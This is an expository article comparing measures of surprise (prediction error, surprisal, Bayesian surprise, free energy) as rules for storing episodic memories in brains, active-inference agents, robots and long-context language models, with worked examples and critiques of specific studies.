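# Storing Experiences by Surprise: Prediction Error and the Formation of Episodic Memory in Agents and Brains

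## Episodic memory, prediction error and the measures of surprise

Episodic memory is memory for particular events, including what happened and where or when. People use it to recall last Tuesday's dinner. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is general knowledge, and people usually can't say when they learned it. Psychologists study episodic memory in people and animals, and engineers build artificial versions so that programs can consult past experiences or learn from them again. Neither brains nor programs can record everything, and one proposal is that they store the events they predicted badly. However, "surprise" has several mathematical definitions, and an event that is surprising under one may not be surprising under another.

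The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term "episodic memory" in 1972, and Renoult and Rugg's *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction* traces how his definitions changed. He first described episodic memory as a system for "temporally dated episodes or events" and the relations among them in time and space. He contrasted it with semantic memory, a "mental thesaurus" of words, concepts and rules that holds no record of how they were learned. He later widened semantic memory to cover knowledge of the world in general, and added requirements to his definition of episodic memory. *Episodic memory* (2002), his review of the idea's first thirty years, ties it to the self, to subjective time and to "autonoetic" consciousness, the awareness of having lived through the event oneself. Nobody knows how to test for that awareness in a rat or a computer program,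 so comparisons across species and machines use the earlier, less demanding definition.

Tulving held from the start that episodic and semantic memory depend on each other. The surprise proposal relies on this dependence, because failed predictions are supposed to trigger storage and those predictions come from general knowledge.

### A fast store and a slow learner

The standard explanation for why there are two kinds of memory is the theory of complementary learning systems. *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) drew this theory from the behaviour of artificial neural networks. Such a network stores everything it learns in one shared set of connection strengths, so learning a new item quickly changes connections that older items depend on. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* describes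 the result, usually called catastrophic forgetting, in which training on task B can erase task A because the connections that solve B may not solve A. A network can avoid this by learning in small steps, with old and new items mixed together, but then it can't retain something that happened only once.

McClelland and colleagues propose that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, records a single event immediately, then repeatedly reinstates it in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Each reinstatement changes the neocortical connections slightly. This replay mixes the new event with everything else the neocortex is learning.

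The main evidence comes from amnesia. After surgeons removed large parts of the patient HM's hippocampal system, he formed almost no new memories of events and lost those of the preceding weeks and months, but his memories of the remote past seemed intact. In two experiments, rats whose hippocampal system was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance, while rats whose damage came later performed much better. A longer wait could not have helped if the memory had simply faded in two separate stores, so something must have moved or changed form in the meantime.

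Singh and Schapiro (2026), in *Evidence for complementary learning systems within the hippocampus*, point out that people learn regularities within minutes, which is too fast for a slow-learning neocortex, and that amnesic patients do badly at this as well. Their model keeps the division of labour between storing episodes and learning regularities, but places both inside the hippocampus. The pathway that stores episodes runs through the dentate gyrus, where only 1–2% of cells fire at a time, so even similar events get distinct codes. A more direct pathway uses overlapping codes to learn what events have in common.

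*Modeling the function of episodic memory in spatial learning* uses simulations to compare two ways an agent can use a stored episode. The agent can retrieve the episode and act on it directly, which allows learning from a single experience, or it can replay the episode as training data. An event worth retrieving is not necessarily a good training example.

### The selection problem

An agent with a bounded memory store must leave out most of its experience, both because space is limited and because a larger store is harder to search. Singh and Schapiro note that finding what separate memories have in common by retrieving them one at a time takes more work as the number of memories grows. The agent therefore needs a write gate, a rule for which experiences to store. In its simplest form, the agent computes a quantity $m$ for each event and stores the event if $m$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

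Quent, Henson and Greve (2021), in *A predictive account of how novelty influences declarative memory*, illustrate the prediction-based rule with a commuter who drives the same urban road every morning and one day finds a flock of sheep blocking it. The commuter will remember that drive and forget the others. A driver who lives beside a sheep farm will not remember such a drive, because they expect to see sheep on the road.

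The example fits the proposal, but it also fits an alternative that Quent and colleagues mention, in which the hippocampus automatically records every attended experience and most of the records then fade. Selection would then happen through forgetting rather than at encoding. A single memory test the next day can't easily distinguish the two accounts, because it measures only the memories that remain. Surprise may also select details within events, as well as selecting between events. In the model of *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation*, the hippocampus keeps a short conceptual code for an event plus its surprising details, and the neocortex fills in the rest at recall.

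### From prediction error to change of belief

The oldest candidate for $m$ is prediction error. If an agent predicts the value $\hat{o}$ and observes $o$, then

$$\delta = o - \hat{o}$$

is the signed prediction error, and its size $|\delta|$ is the unsigned prediction error. When the quantity is reward, $\delta$ is the reward prediction error. Someone who expects 20 coins and gets 50 has an error of +30; someone who expects 80 and gets 50 has an error of −30. The unsigned error is 30 for both.

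Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, describe how signed error came to drive theories of learning. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, an animal that has learned to expect food after a tone changes the strength of that association by

$$\Delta V = \alpha\beta(\lambda - V),$$

where $V$ is what the animal expects from all the cues present, $\lambda$ is the level the actual outcome supports, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the speed. When $\lambda = V$ the animal learns nothing. Temporal-difference learning, a later method common in artificial agents, extends the idea to future reward: the error becomes $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, with $r$ the reward just received, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ the values of the old and the new situation, and $\gamma$ a discount on the future. Barto and colleagues also separate surprise from novelty. To detect novelty one has to check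 whether the thing has occurred before, whereas surprise needs only a comparison with an expectation, and a perfectly familiar thing can turn up unexpectedly.

Subtraction works for coins but not for sheep, which are not larger or smaller than the road signs the commuter expected. Surprisal gets round this by using probabilities:

$$S(o) = -\log_2 p(o).$$

An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits. For numerical predictions, if the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width, surprisal rises with the squared error, so a gate on either measure would rank events identically. The rankings can differ when the width varies. An error of 10 is two standard deviations when the standard deviation is 5, but only half of one when it is 20. This width is one measure of prediction uncertainty, which the model has before any outcome arrives.

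Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, objected that improbable data may teach an observer nothing. They proposed measuring how far the data move the observer's beliefs. Let $p(\theta)$ be the belief about some unknown $\theta$ before the observation (the prior) and $p(\theta|o)$ the belief after it (the posterior). Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between them:

$$BS(o) = \int p(\theta|o)\,\log_2\frac{p(\theta|o)}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

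It is zero exactly when the observation leaves beliefs where they were.

### A worked example with coins

When a coin known to be fair lands heads, the outcome had probability 1/2, so its surprisal is 1 bit. The Bayesian surprise is 0, because the outcome doesn't change the observer's beliefs about the coin.

Now take a coin whose probability of heads, $\theta$, could be anything from 0 to 1, all values equally likely. Averaged over those values, the probability of heads on the first toss is again 1/2, and the surprisal is again 1 bit. But heads makes large values of $\theta$ more credible than small ones. By Bayes' rule the flat prior $p(\theta)=1$ becomes the posterior $2\theta$, and

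$$BS = \int_0^1 2\theta \log_2(2\theta)\,d\theta = 1 - \frac{1}{2\ln 2} \approx 0.28 \text{ bits}.$$

Two further cases show how far the measures can drift apart.

| Observation | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads from a coin known to be fair | 1 | 0 |
| Heads on the first toss of a coin of unknown bias | 1 | 0.28 |
| Heads from that same coin after 50 heads and 50 tails | 1 | 0.007 |
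| Tails from a coin known to land heads 99% of the time | 6.64 | 0 |

KL divergence is not symmetric, and papers differ in which direction they use. *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) gives both versions. Swapping the prior and posterior changes the value for the first toss of the unknown coin from 0.28 bits to 0.44. The value for the fair coin is 0 in both directions.

### Which part of free energy measures change of belief

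Exact Bayesian updating is often too expensive to compute. An agent can instead keep an approximate belief $q(\theta)$ and adjust it to minimise the variational free energy, which Yanagisawa and Honda (2025), in *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain*, break down as

$$F = \underbrace{D_{KL}[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)]}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[\log_2 p(o|\theta)]}_{\text{accuracy}}.$$

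Complexity is the part that measures change of belief: it says how far $q$ has moved from the prior. Subtracting accuracy adds the misfit that remains between the belief and the data. The same quantity can also be written

$$F = D_{KL}[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta|o)] - \log_2 p(o).$$

The divergence here is never negative, so free energy is never below surprisal, and the two are equal when $q$ is the exact posterior. Complexity is then the Bayesian surprise, and surprisal is the sum of Bayesian surprise and the remaining misfit. For the unknown coin, the 1 bit of surprisal consists of 0.28 bits of Bayesian surprise and 0.72 bits of misfit, while for the fair coin the whole bit is misfit.

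Free energy also depends on when it is measured. Before the agent updates, $q$ is still the prior, complexity is zero, and the unknown coin's free energy is 1.44 bits. Updating lowers it to 1 bit, and the drop of 0.44 bits is the swapped version of Bayesian surprise. The fair coin's free energy stays at 1 bit. A threshold on fully minimised free energy therefore behaves like a threshold on surprisal and doesn't distinguish the two coins, but a threshold on complexity, or on free energy before the update, does. Anyone building an agent that stores events when free energy crosses a threshold has to choose among these three quantities.

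### What different gates would store

A gate that stores any event with a surprisal above 5 bits would keep the rare tails from the 99% coin and ignore the first toss of the unknown coin. A gate that stores any event with a Bayesian surprise above 0.2 bits would do the opposite.

Television static is an everyday example of high surprisal without Bayesian surprise, which *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* calls the "snow-screen paradox". Once a viewer knows that the screen shows noise, even a frame of only 100 random black-and-white pixels still has a surprisal of 100 bits. The frames no longer change the viewer's beliefs, so their Bayesian surprise is zero. An agent that stored experiences with high surprisal would therefore fill its memory with static.

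Bayesian surprise can also miss important events. Someone who wins a lottery at known odds learns nothing about the lottery, so a gate that tracks only beliefs about the odds would discard the win. It would keep the win if its model also included beliefs about the winner's bank balance. The measure depends on which unknowns the designer puts into the model, so two gates that both use Bayesian surprise may disagree because their models include different unknowns. Such a gate also stores a lot while beliefs are uncertain and very little once they settle, as the fall from 0.28 to 0.007 bits shows.

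Faraji, Preuschoff and Gerstner raise a different problem in *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016). An agent can compute Bayesian surprise only after it has changed its beliefs, but the brain responds to surprise within about 400 milliseconds. This is a serious problem if surprise is supposed to control the update itself, but a milder one for a write gate, which can hold the event briefly and then store or discard it after the update.

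Studies disagree on which measure of surprise best fits people. Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching video and found that 72% of gaze shifts went to places with above-average Bayesian surprise, which predicted where people looked better than five other measures did. *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences* found that an approximation to surprisal predicted listeners' ratings of unpredictability well and Bayesian surprise did much worse, even though the correlation between the two was above 0.9. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* reviews brain recordings that link surprisal to activity over the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, and Bayesian surprise to activity further forward. The brain may well compute both. But these studies measured gaze, ratings and brain activity rather than memory, so they don't establish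 which quantity, if either, controls storage.

The list of candidates is longer still. Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner (2022), in *A taxonomy of surprise definitions*, count 18 definitions and sort them into four families:

- Prediction surprise measures how unlikely or how far off the observation was. Prediction errors, surprisal and minimised free energy belong here.
- Change-point detection surprise asks whether the world has just changed. It compares how probable the observation would be if the agent threw away what it had learned with how probable it is under current beliefs.
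- Confidence-corrected surprise, the proposal of Faraji and colleagues, counts a failed prediction for more when the agent was sure of itself.
- Information gain covers Bayesian surprise and its relatives.

Their most useful result for interpreting experiments is that no data can favour one definition of surprise over another if the two measures always rise together. Surprisal and the main change-point measure do so whenever the agent starts out expecting all outcomes equally, which is the case in 11 of the 13 types of experiment they list. An experiment can therefore show that "surprise" matters without showing which measure of surprise is responsible.

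### How researchers test memory in people

In a typical experiment, people see a series of pictures or words, some of which violate a prediction by design. Often they don't know that a memory test will follow. In a recognition test, they later see old items mixed with new ones and judge which are old. An "old" response counts as a hit if the item is old and as a false alarm if it is new. Someone who answered "old" every time would score 100% hits, so researchers correct for false alarms. The simplest correction subtracts the false alarm rate from the hit rate, so 80% hits and 30% false alarms give a score of 50 percentage points.

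Recall is harder, because people must produce the item themselves, either freely or in response to a cue such as the other half of a pair. In a source memory test, people report the circumstances in which they saw the item, such as which list the word was in or which scene appeared with the face.

Some of these tests measure episodic memory better than others. Many psychologists hold that two processes support recognition. Recollection brings back the event with its context, while familiarity is the sense of having met something before, as with a face one can't place. Familiarity alone can produce a correct answer on a recognition test. As Renoult and Rugg put it, the standard tests are not "process-pure". Surprise might strengthen one process but not the other, so an effect found in recognition but not in source memory is weak evidence about records of particular events.

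The test can also create an effect that looks like better storage. Quent and colleagues discuss a design from 1995 in which people studied a list of words, then a second list that mixed some of those words with new ones, and then had to pick out the words from the second list. They did better with the new words. Critics replied that people remembered the repeated words but confused which list they came from. Later versions reduced this confusion, for example by giving each list a different task, and people still did better with the new words.

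To observe encoding itself, researchers record brain activity while people study each item, then test their memory. The difference in activity between items later remembered and items later forgotten is called the subsequent memory effect. Confusion at the test can't have produced this difference, because the activity was recorded beforehand. The effect is still only a correlation. A surprising item also draws attention, and attention alone could increase both the activity and the chance of remembering the item.

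## Storing an event when free energy crosses a threshold

Zakharov, Crosby and Fountas (2020), in *Episodic Memory for Learning Subjective-Timescale Models*, built an agent that stores a moment only when its model predicted that moment badly. A single surprise score and a single threshold decide what enters the store, which makes the agent an unusually direct implementation of the surprise proposal. An agent's model usually predicts one time step at a time, so a plan that reaches far ahead needs many predictions, and their errors accumulate. To improve planning, the researchers trained a second model, the subjective-timescale model, to predict from one stored moment to the next.

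### The source in time perception

The rule comes from research on how people judge durations. Busy scenes seem to last longer than uneventful ones, which suggests that people may judge time by how much happens rather than by an internal clock. *Bayesian sense of time in biological and artificial brains* (Fountas and Zakharov, 2022) describes an early test of this idea by Roseboom and colleagues (2019). Roseboom's team fed videos of 1 to 64 seconds to AlexNet, a neural network that classifies photographs, and measured how much the activity of its artificial neurons changed between frames. Each change above a threshold counted as one event, and a regression converted the count into seconds. The regression was fitted to the true durations, not to people's estimates, yet its results showed some human biases, such as estimates that were drawn towards the average duration.

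*A predictive processing model of episodic memory and time perception* (Fountas, Sylaidi et al., 2022) describes a model in which each layer of a perceptual hierarchy predicts its own activity, and a large enough prediction error creates an episodic memory. The model estimates elapsed time from the number of these memories. About 13,000 people judged the length of natural scenes lasting up to about a minute. The model reproduced the main differences in their judgements between busy and quiet scenes, between attentive and distracted viewers, and between judging time as it passes and judging it afterwards. The last difference is hard to capture because the biases run in opposite directions in the two cases.

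These results support surprise-driven storage only indirectly. People reported durations, and a count of surprises could track felt time even if the brain stored everything. The model also doesn't depend strictly on surprise. Its threshold decays when nothing surprising happens, so even a dull stretch eventually produces a memory (Zakharov, 2020, *Active Inference with Episodic Memory in the Animal-AI Environment*). The subjective-timescale model uses a fixed threshold instead.

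### How the agent scores a moment

The agent uses active inference, a framework from neuroscience in which perception and action both serve to reduce variational free energy. It adjusts its beliefs to fit what it observes and chooses actions that it expects to lead to low free energy. Active inference represents goals as expectations. This agent has a built-in expectation of seeing green, the colour of the object it should reach, so reaching that object lowers its free energy.

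An encoder network compresses each camera image, only 32 by 32 pixels, into a state. The state consists of ten numbers, each with a mean and a variance, so it is a set of ten bell curves. A decoder reconstructs the image from the state. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and the chosen action, and a habitual network proposes actions without planning. For image $o_t$, state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, the free energy is

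$$F_t = -\mathbb{E}_{q(s_t)}[\log p(o_t|s_t)] + D_{KL}[q(s_t)\,\|\,p(s_t|s_{t-1},a_{t-1})] + \mathbb{E}_{q(s_t)}\big[D_{KL}[q(a_t)\,\|\,p(a_t)]\big].$$

- The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the image badly. It is the accuracy term from the previous section with its minus sign.
- The second term is the KL divergence between the state $q(s_t)$ that the encoder infers from the image and the state that the transition model predicted. It corresponds to complexity, with the model's prediction as the prior.
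- The third term is the gap between the habitual network's choice of action and the planner's.

The agent applies the storage threshold only to the second term, not to free energy as a whole, so a blurry reconstruction alone will not trigger storage. Zakharov and colleagues call this term the free energy of the transition model, and Fountas and Zakharov call it Bayesian surprise.

Zakharov based this choice on an earlier stage of the project, when the agent needed a score for deciding which experiences to train on most often. Zakharov ranked the agent's past experiences by different parts of the free energy. The sum of the first two terms put mostly walls at the top. The walls and floor tiles contain more fine detail than the encoder can fit into ten numbers, so, as with television static, their reconstructions stay poor however long training lasts. The second term alone put scenes with coloured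 spheres at the top, including spheres that had just come into view. Zakharov judged the scores by inspecting these images and did not compare how well agents performed with each score.

### A worked example with bell curves

Suppose the state is a single number, and the predicted and inferred states are both Gaussians (bell curves) with a variance of 1. If their means are $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$, the KL divergence is

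$$D_{KL} = \frac{(\mu_q - \mu_p)^2}{2}$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Let the threshold be 1 nat. If the inferred mean is 0.5 away from the prediction, the score is 0.125 and the agent drops the moment. If it is 3 away, the score is 4.5 and the agent stores it. The dividing line is a shift of about 1.41.

The variances matter too. With standard deviations $\sigma_p$ for the prediction and $\sigma_q$ for the inferred state, the general formula is

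$$D_{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 + (\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

| Shift in the mean | SD of prediction | SD of inferred state | Score (nats) | Stored at a threshold of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | Yes |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.15 | Yes, barely |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 1.13 | Yes |

In the third row the prediction was vaguer, so the same shift counts for much less. In the fourth row the prediction was centred exactly on the right value, so the ordinary prediction error is zero. But the prediction was so vague that the image still narrowed the agent's belief a great deal. The gate therefore stores some moments because the agent was unsure beforehand, even though its best guess was correct.

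The real agent adds up the scores of the ten numbers and compares the total with a threshold of 5. With unit variances, a shift of 1 in every number would just reach the threshold, as would a shift of about 3.2 in a single number. Zakharov and colleagues set the threshold by hand after looking at the distribution of scores, so its value applies only to this agent and environment.

Squaring the shift removes its direction, and the formula doesn't include reward, so the rule is a poor match for some of the evidence behind it. Zakharov and colleagues cite three studies of people: *Does prediction error drive one-shot declarative learning?* by Greve and colleagues (2017), *Positive reward prediction errors strengthen incidental memory encoding* by Jang and colleagues (2018), and *Dissociable effects of surprising rewards on learning and memory* by Rouhani, Norman and Niv (2018). The last two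 concern surprising rewards, and the effect in Jang and colleagues' title depends on the error being positive, but this gate does not distinguish positive errors from negative ones.

### From stored moments to a new model

The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Zakharov and colleagues train an ordinary active inference agent, including a transition model that predicts one time step ahead.
2. The trained agent moves around its environment, and the second free-energy term gives each transition a score.
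3. If the score exceeds the threshold, the agent stores the state's means and variances, a link to the previous memory, and all the actions it takes until the next memory.
4. At the end of each episode (one attempt at the task), the agent saves the chain of memories as a sequence.
5. A new transition model trains on these sequences alone and replaces the old one for planning.

The new model is an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information forward from earlier inputs. It takes one memory and an action and predicts the next memory. Training reduces the KL divergence between this prediction and the state that the agent stored next. Consecutive memories may be one time step or dozens of steps apart, but the model treats either gap as a single step.

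The gaps between memories vary, and dozens of actions may separate two memories, which makes it hard to represent the agent's actions to the model. Zakharov at first gave the model only the action taken immediately after each memory, and the model's predictions for left, right and forward hardly differed. The final version traces the agent's path between the two memories and reduces it to one direction. A path that ends within 22.5 degrees of straight ahead counts as "forward", and other paths count as "left" or "right". This improved the predictions, but it discards the order of the actions, which would matter in an environment where the agent had to walk around a wall.

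The agent uses its stored events only as training data and never looks them up while acting. Its success or failure therefore tests whether surprising events make good training data, but provides little evidence about whether they are worth recalling.

### Missing information and flaws in the model

Zakharov and colleagues distinguish two sources of high scores. The first is missing information, which causes what they call epistemic surprise. For example, when the agent turns away from a wall and a green sphere comes into view, no model could have predicted the sphere from the previous image. The second is flaws in the model. A scene with several spheres of different sizes, colours and positions has many details to get wrong, and the errors add up, even if everything in the scene was visible a moment earlier.

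Flaws in the model account for most of the high scores. Zakharov warns that calling the stored events surprising may be a mistake, since most are complicated instead. This makes the agent a weaker example of storage by surprise. A person stores an unexpected flock of sheep because it is rare, but the agent often stores a scene because its transition model predicts that kind of scene badly.

This is partly because the agent's score concerns only the state of the current scene, whereas Bayesian surprise about a coin's bias fades as the tosses add up. The agent's transition model stays fixed while it collects memories, so a type of scene that the model predicts badly can score highly on every visit. More training before collection would probably reduce the number of these memories and leave a larger share of true surprises.

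The flaws happen to be useful in this environment because objects are the main source of complexity and the rewards are objects. A gate that selects complicated scenes therefore also selects important ones. If the environment contained intricate moving patterns unrelated to reward, the same gate could fill the store with them.

### The Animal-AI test

Zakharov and colleagues tested the agent in Animal-AI, a simulated three-dimensional arena whose tasks come from research on animal cognition. The agent has a first-person view and can move forward, turn left or turn right. Each randomly generated arena contained three spheres. Green gave a reward and ended the episode, yellow gave a reward without ending it, and red gave a penalty and ended it. An episode lasted at most 500 steps, and each agent had 100,000 steps in total. The researchers repeated the test five times.

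The two baseline agents used the original one-step transition model. One planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching sequences of actions, and carried out the whole chosen sequence before planning again. The other used model predictive control, replanning after every action by comparing going left, forward or right for five steps. The subjective-timescale agent used tree search. All three agents shared the same encoder and decoder, so differences in what they could see do not explain the results.

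The subjective-timescale agent collected more total reward than either baseline, and more green and yellow spheres. It took about 6 hours of computing, compared with about 14 for the baseline that planned after every action. The difference is partly because the subjective-timescale agent planned less often. But the baseline that planned after every action hit fewer red spheres. Zakharov and colleagues attribute this to its constant replanning, which let it change course to avoid a red sphere that came close.

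Zakharov also ran the two tree-search agents on fixed layouts, ten times each, with only 250 steps per attempt. When a green sphere lay straight ahead, the subjective-timescale agent reached it, while the baseline struggled as the distance grew. Both agents had trouble finding a sphere that started out of view. The subjective-timescale agent almost always turned around to search, but it tended to turn right and did worse when the sphere was on the left.

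### Longer steps in empty scenes and predicted objects

The baseline's main weakness was that it tended to get stuck at walls. The walls are light brown, which is fairly close to green in pixel values, so looking at a wall partly satisfies the agent's expectation of seeing green. When a green sphere is visible far away, one step forward makes it only slightly larger, whereas turning to a nearby wall immediately fills the view with a near-green color, so the agent turns to the wall. Once there, its one-step predictions show more wall whichever way it turns. No action looks better than another, so the planner produces mixed sequences of left and right turns that never move the agent away from the wall.

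The new transition model changes both predictions. In an empty part of the arena, few moments pass the threshold, so neighbouring memories are many time steps apart. The model therefore learns that going forward from such a scene leads to a much later state, where the sphere is close and large. Near objects, most moments pass the threshold, so the memories are close together and the model learns small steps. These differences in step size come from the spacing of the memories and were not programmed. They let the planner look far ahead in empty space and plan in detail near objects, with about the same amount of computing. Making fewer predictions also leaves fewer chances for errors to build up.

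The model predicts objects for a related reason. Stored sequences often include the moment when the agent turned from a wall and a sphere came into view, but leave out many turns that revealed nothing. A model trained on them learns that turning often reveals a sphere. When Zakharov generated 50 random predictions, several began with an empty scene and later showed spheres. The one-step model predicted no spheres from the same scenes because it had learned the most typical next image, which in a sparse arena contains no sphere.

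These predictions are often wrong about where the spheres are, as Zakharov and colleagues acknowledge, but they still get the agent away from the wall. The researchers also note that the predicted walls change shape correctly as the agent turns, and suggest that the predicted spheres are therefore unlikely to be random. That inference is weak, because a model could learn the geometry of the room and still place spheres at random. False expectations do little harm in this test because exploring is nearly always better than staring at a wall, but they would do more harm if the agent were penalized for every search.

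### Whether the gain comes from surprise

The subjective-timescale agent beat the baselines, but it differed from them in more than its use of surprise. The closest comparison is with the baseline that also used tree search:

| | Baseline with tree search | Subjective-timescale agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the transition model | Transitions between consecutive steps | Sequences of states that scored above 5 |
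| Type of transition model | Feed-forward network, with no memory of earlier states | LSTM, which carries information forward |
| Search settings | 30 simulations, 1 predicted step deep | 15 simulations, 3 predicted steps deep |
| Actions in the training data | Single actions | Whole paths reduced to one direction |

Any of these differences could have contributed. The most serious rival explanation is that the agent benefited from skipping time steps, regardless of how those steps were chosen. If an agent stored every tenth state and trained the same LSTM on the result, its model would also predict a fast approach to a distant sphere and accumulate less error. It might also predict objects more often, because a sphere with a 2% chance of coming into view at each time step has about an 18% chance of doing so at least once in ten steps.

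Zakharov and colleagues did not compare the surprise rule with storing states at regular intervals or at random. Their test therefore shows that a model trained on selected moments can plan better than one trained on every step, but not that surprise is a good way to select those moments. A fair control would store as many states as the surprise rule does, so that the average gap between them was the same. The surprise rule could still lead to better planning, because it gives the model finer steps near objects, which regular or random storage would not.

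Zakharov notes that the predicted objects might come from the LSTM's ability to carry information forward rather than from the choice of memories, and proposes a test against an LSTM trained on every time step. Zakharov, Crosby and Fountas (2021), in *Episodic Memory for Subjective-Timescale Models*, later addressed this concern in part by adding the method to Dreamer, an agent whose transition model already carries information forward. The new version again collected more reward in visual foraging tasks, which makes the LSTM a less likely explanation for the gain. However, the comparison was still with agents trained at the environment's own pace, so skipping steps remains a possible cause.

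Fountas and Zakharov describe models by Neitz and colleagues (2018) and Jayaraman and colleagues (2018) that follow the opposite storage rule, skipping to the most predictable future states. When a ball rolls through a cluttered room, for instance, its final resting place may be easier to predict than its position halfway through a bounce, and may be all a planner needs. In this section's terms, these models select states with the smallest KL divergence between the predicted and inferred states, while the subjective-timescale model stores an event when that divergence is large. Both approaches avoid predicting every intermediate step. If they improved planning equally on the same task, skipping steps would be the more likely cause of the benefit. If the surprise rule did better with gaps of the same average length, the additional benefit would be due to surprise.

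## Surprise as a storage rule in language models and robots

Zakharov and colleagues did not test whether choosing moments by surprise works better than choosing them at fixed intervals or at random. Some later studies do, but their systems use surprise in different ways, which affects what the results can show. One robot uses surprise to choose which moments to keep, as in the original proposal. A language-model system keeps everything it reads and uses surprise only to divide the text into events. Other systems use surprise to decide when to change an existing memory, such as a matrix of numbers inside a network or a list of beliefs about a person.

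### Choosing which moments a robot keeps

A robot that works for hours may get an instruction that refers to the past, such as to return to the place where a golf cart stopped. In *Worth Remembering*, Gorlo, Wise and colleagues (2026) built an episodic memory for such requests. Their robot already used DAAAM, which maps the objects around the robot and tracks how they change. An object map doesn't record passing events, such as somebody opening a door, so the researchers added short video clips and stored them only at surprising moments.

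Gorlo and colleagues first had to choose what the robot should predict. If it predicted pixels, leaves rustling in the wind would cause a large error in every frame, just as television static would. They therefore measure surprise on the output of V-JEPA-2, a network trained on large amounts of video to fill in hidden parts. It predicts an abstract description of each hidden part rather than its pixels, so training does little to make it keep unpredictable details, such as the position of each leaf.

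The system computes its surprise score in three steps:

1. V-JEPA-2 compresses the latest 64 frames into a list of 1,024 numbers, $z_t$. The next list covers 63 of the same frames and one new one, so a sudden change in the numbers points to something new in the latest frame.
2. For each number, the system fits a bell curve to the previous 64 values, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. These curves are its prediction.
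3. It measures how many standard deviations each number lies from its mean, and averages over all $D = 1{,}024$ of them:

$$s(t) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{|z_t[d]-\mu[d]|}{\sigma[d]}.$$

Gorlo and colleagues present this score as a stand-in for Bayesian surprise. They treat the bell curve as the belief and measure the change in belief as the KL divergence between the curves before and after the new frame joins the window. For a single number $x$ standard deviations from its mean, in a window of $W$ frames, they approximate the divergence as $x^2/2W^2$. Surprisal also rises with $x^2$, so they treat the two measures as equivalent.

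That approximation counts only the shift in the curve's centre. The new frame also changes the curve's width, which adds about $(x^2-1)^2/4W^2$, and this part is larger once $x$ exceeds about 1.9. Both measures still rank the deviations of a single number in the same order. Across 1,024 numbers the order can differ, because the divergence gives far more weight to a few extreme values than an average of distances does. Surprisal and Bayesian surprise differed for the fair coin because beliefs about it had settled. Beliefs based on a 64-frame window never settle, so this robot can't separate the two.

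The system stores a clip at each peak of $s(t)$ that rises above

$$\tau = \text{median}(s) + 1.48\,\gamma\,\text{MAD}(s),$$

where MAD is the median distance of the scores from their own median, and $\gamma$ sets the sensitivity (1 in the experiments). The factor 1.48 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. When several peaks crowd together, the system keeps only one. Each stored clip has eight frames, along with the time and the robot's position.

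The test used seven recordings from a robot on a university campus and questions about what happened along the way. GPT-5-mini, a language model, answered the questions using the robot's memory. As a control, two other versions of the memory stored the same number of clips, one at regular intervals and the other at random.

| Memory | Question accuracy | Position error (m) | Time error (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
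| Map only | 0.711 | 41.75 | 1.79 |
| Map and clips at regular intervals | 0.761 | 40.34 | 1.94 |
| Map and clips at random moments | 0.761 | 41.26 | 1.97 |
| Map and clips at surprising moments | 0.796 | 36.57 | 1.51 |

Having any clips raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, and choosing them by surprise added another 3.5. The errors in position and time favour surprise more clearly. Clips from regular or random moments barely improved answers about places and made answers about times worse, which Gorlo and colleagues attribute to redundant images that confused the language model. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the figures are averages of three runs, without a measure of spread. Even so, this is direct evidence that choosing what to store by surprise can work better than storing at regular intervals.

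The benefit probably depends on who asks the questions. The benchmark does not single out surprising events. For example, one question asks which hand a person was using to pull a cart. But Gorlo and colleagues suggest that people tend to refer to things that stood out, so a memory that keeps those things will suit questions from people. It might suit a routine inspection report much less.

The robot stored about 1.28 clips a minute, or 1.7% of all frames. When it consulted them, the language model processed 13% more tokens (words or pieces of words) and had to be able to read images. The more serious limitation is the short window. The storage figures imply about ten frames a second, so the robot's expectations are based on only the last several seconds, and familiar sights can keep surprising it. Gorlo and colleagues suggest adding habituation, a response that weakens with repetition. Habituation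 is also a design aim of the gate in *Surprise-Gated Memory for Live Speaker Diarization* (2026), which describes a system that tells speakers apart and replays what it has stored.

### Cutting a text into events

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so surprisal can be calculated directly from its output. *Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues, 2024) uses surprisal to help existing models handle texts too long for them. These models store two lists of numbers for each token they have read: a key, which helps them find the token again, and a value, which carries the content. In a long text, comparing every new token with all earlier keys takes a lot of computation. EM-LLM, the paper's system, keeps recent tokens directly available, groups older ones into events and retrieves only the few events that look relevant.

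Surprise sets the boundaries between these events. Token $x_t$ may start a new event if

$$-\log P(x_t\,|\,x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}) > \mu + \gamma\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of surprisal over a moving window of recent tokens. Fountas and colleagues describe the method as using Bayesian surprise, but the formula is surprisal. EM-LLM has no write gate, because a dull paragraph enters the store just as an exciting one does. The surprise rule affects only which tokens the model will later retrieve together.

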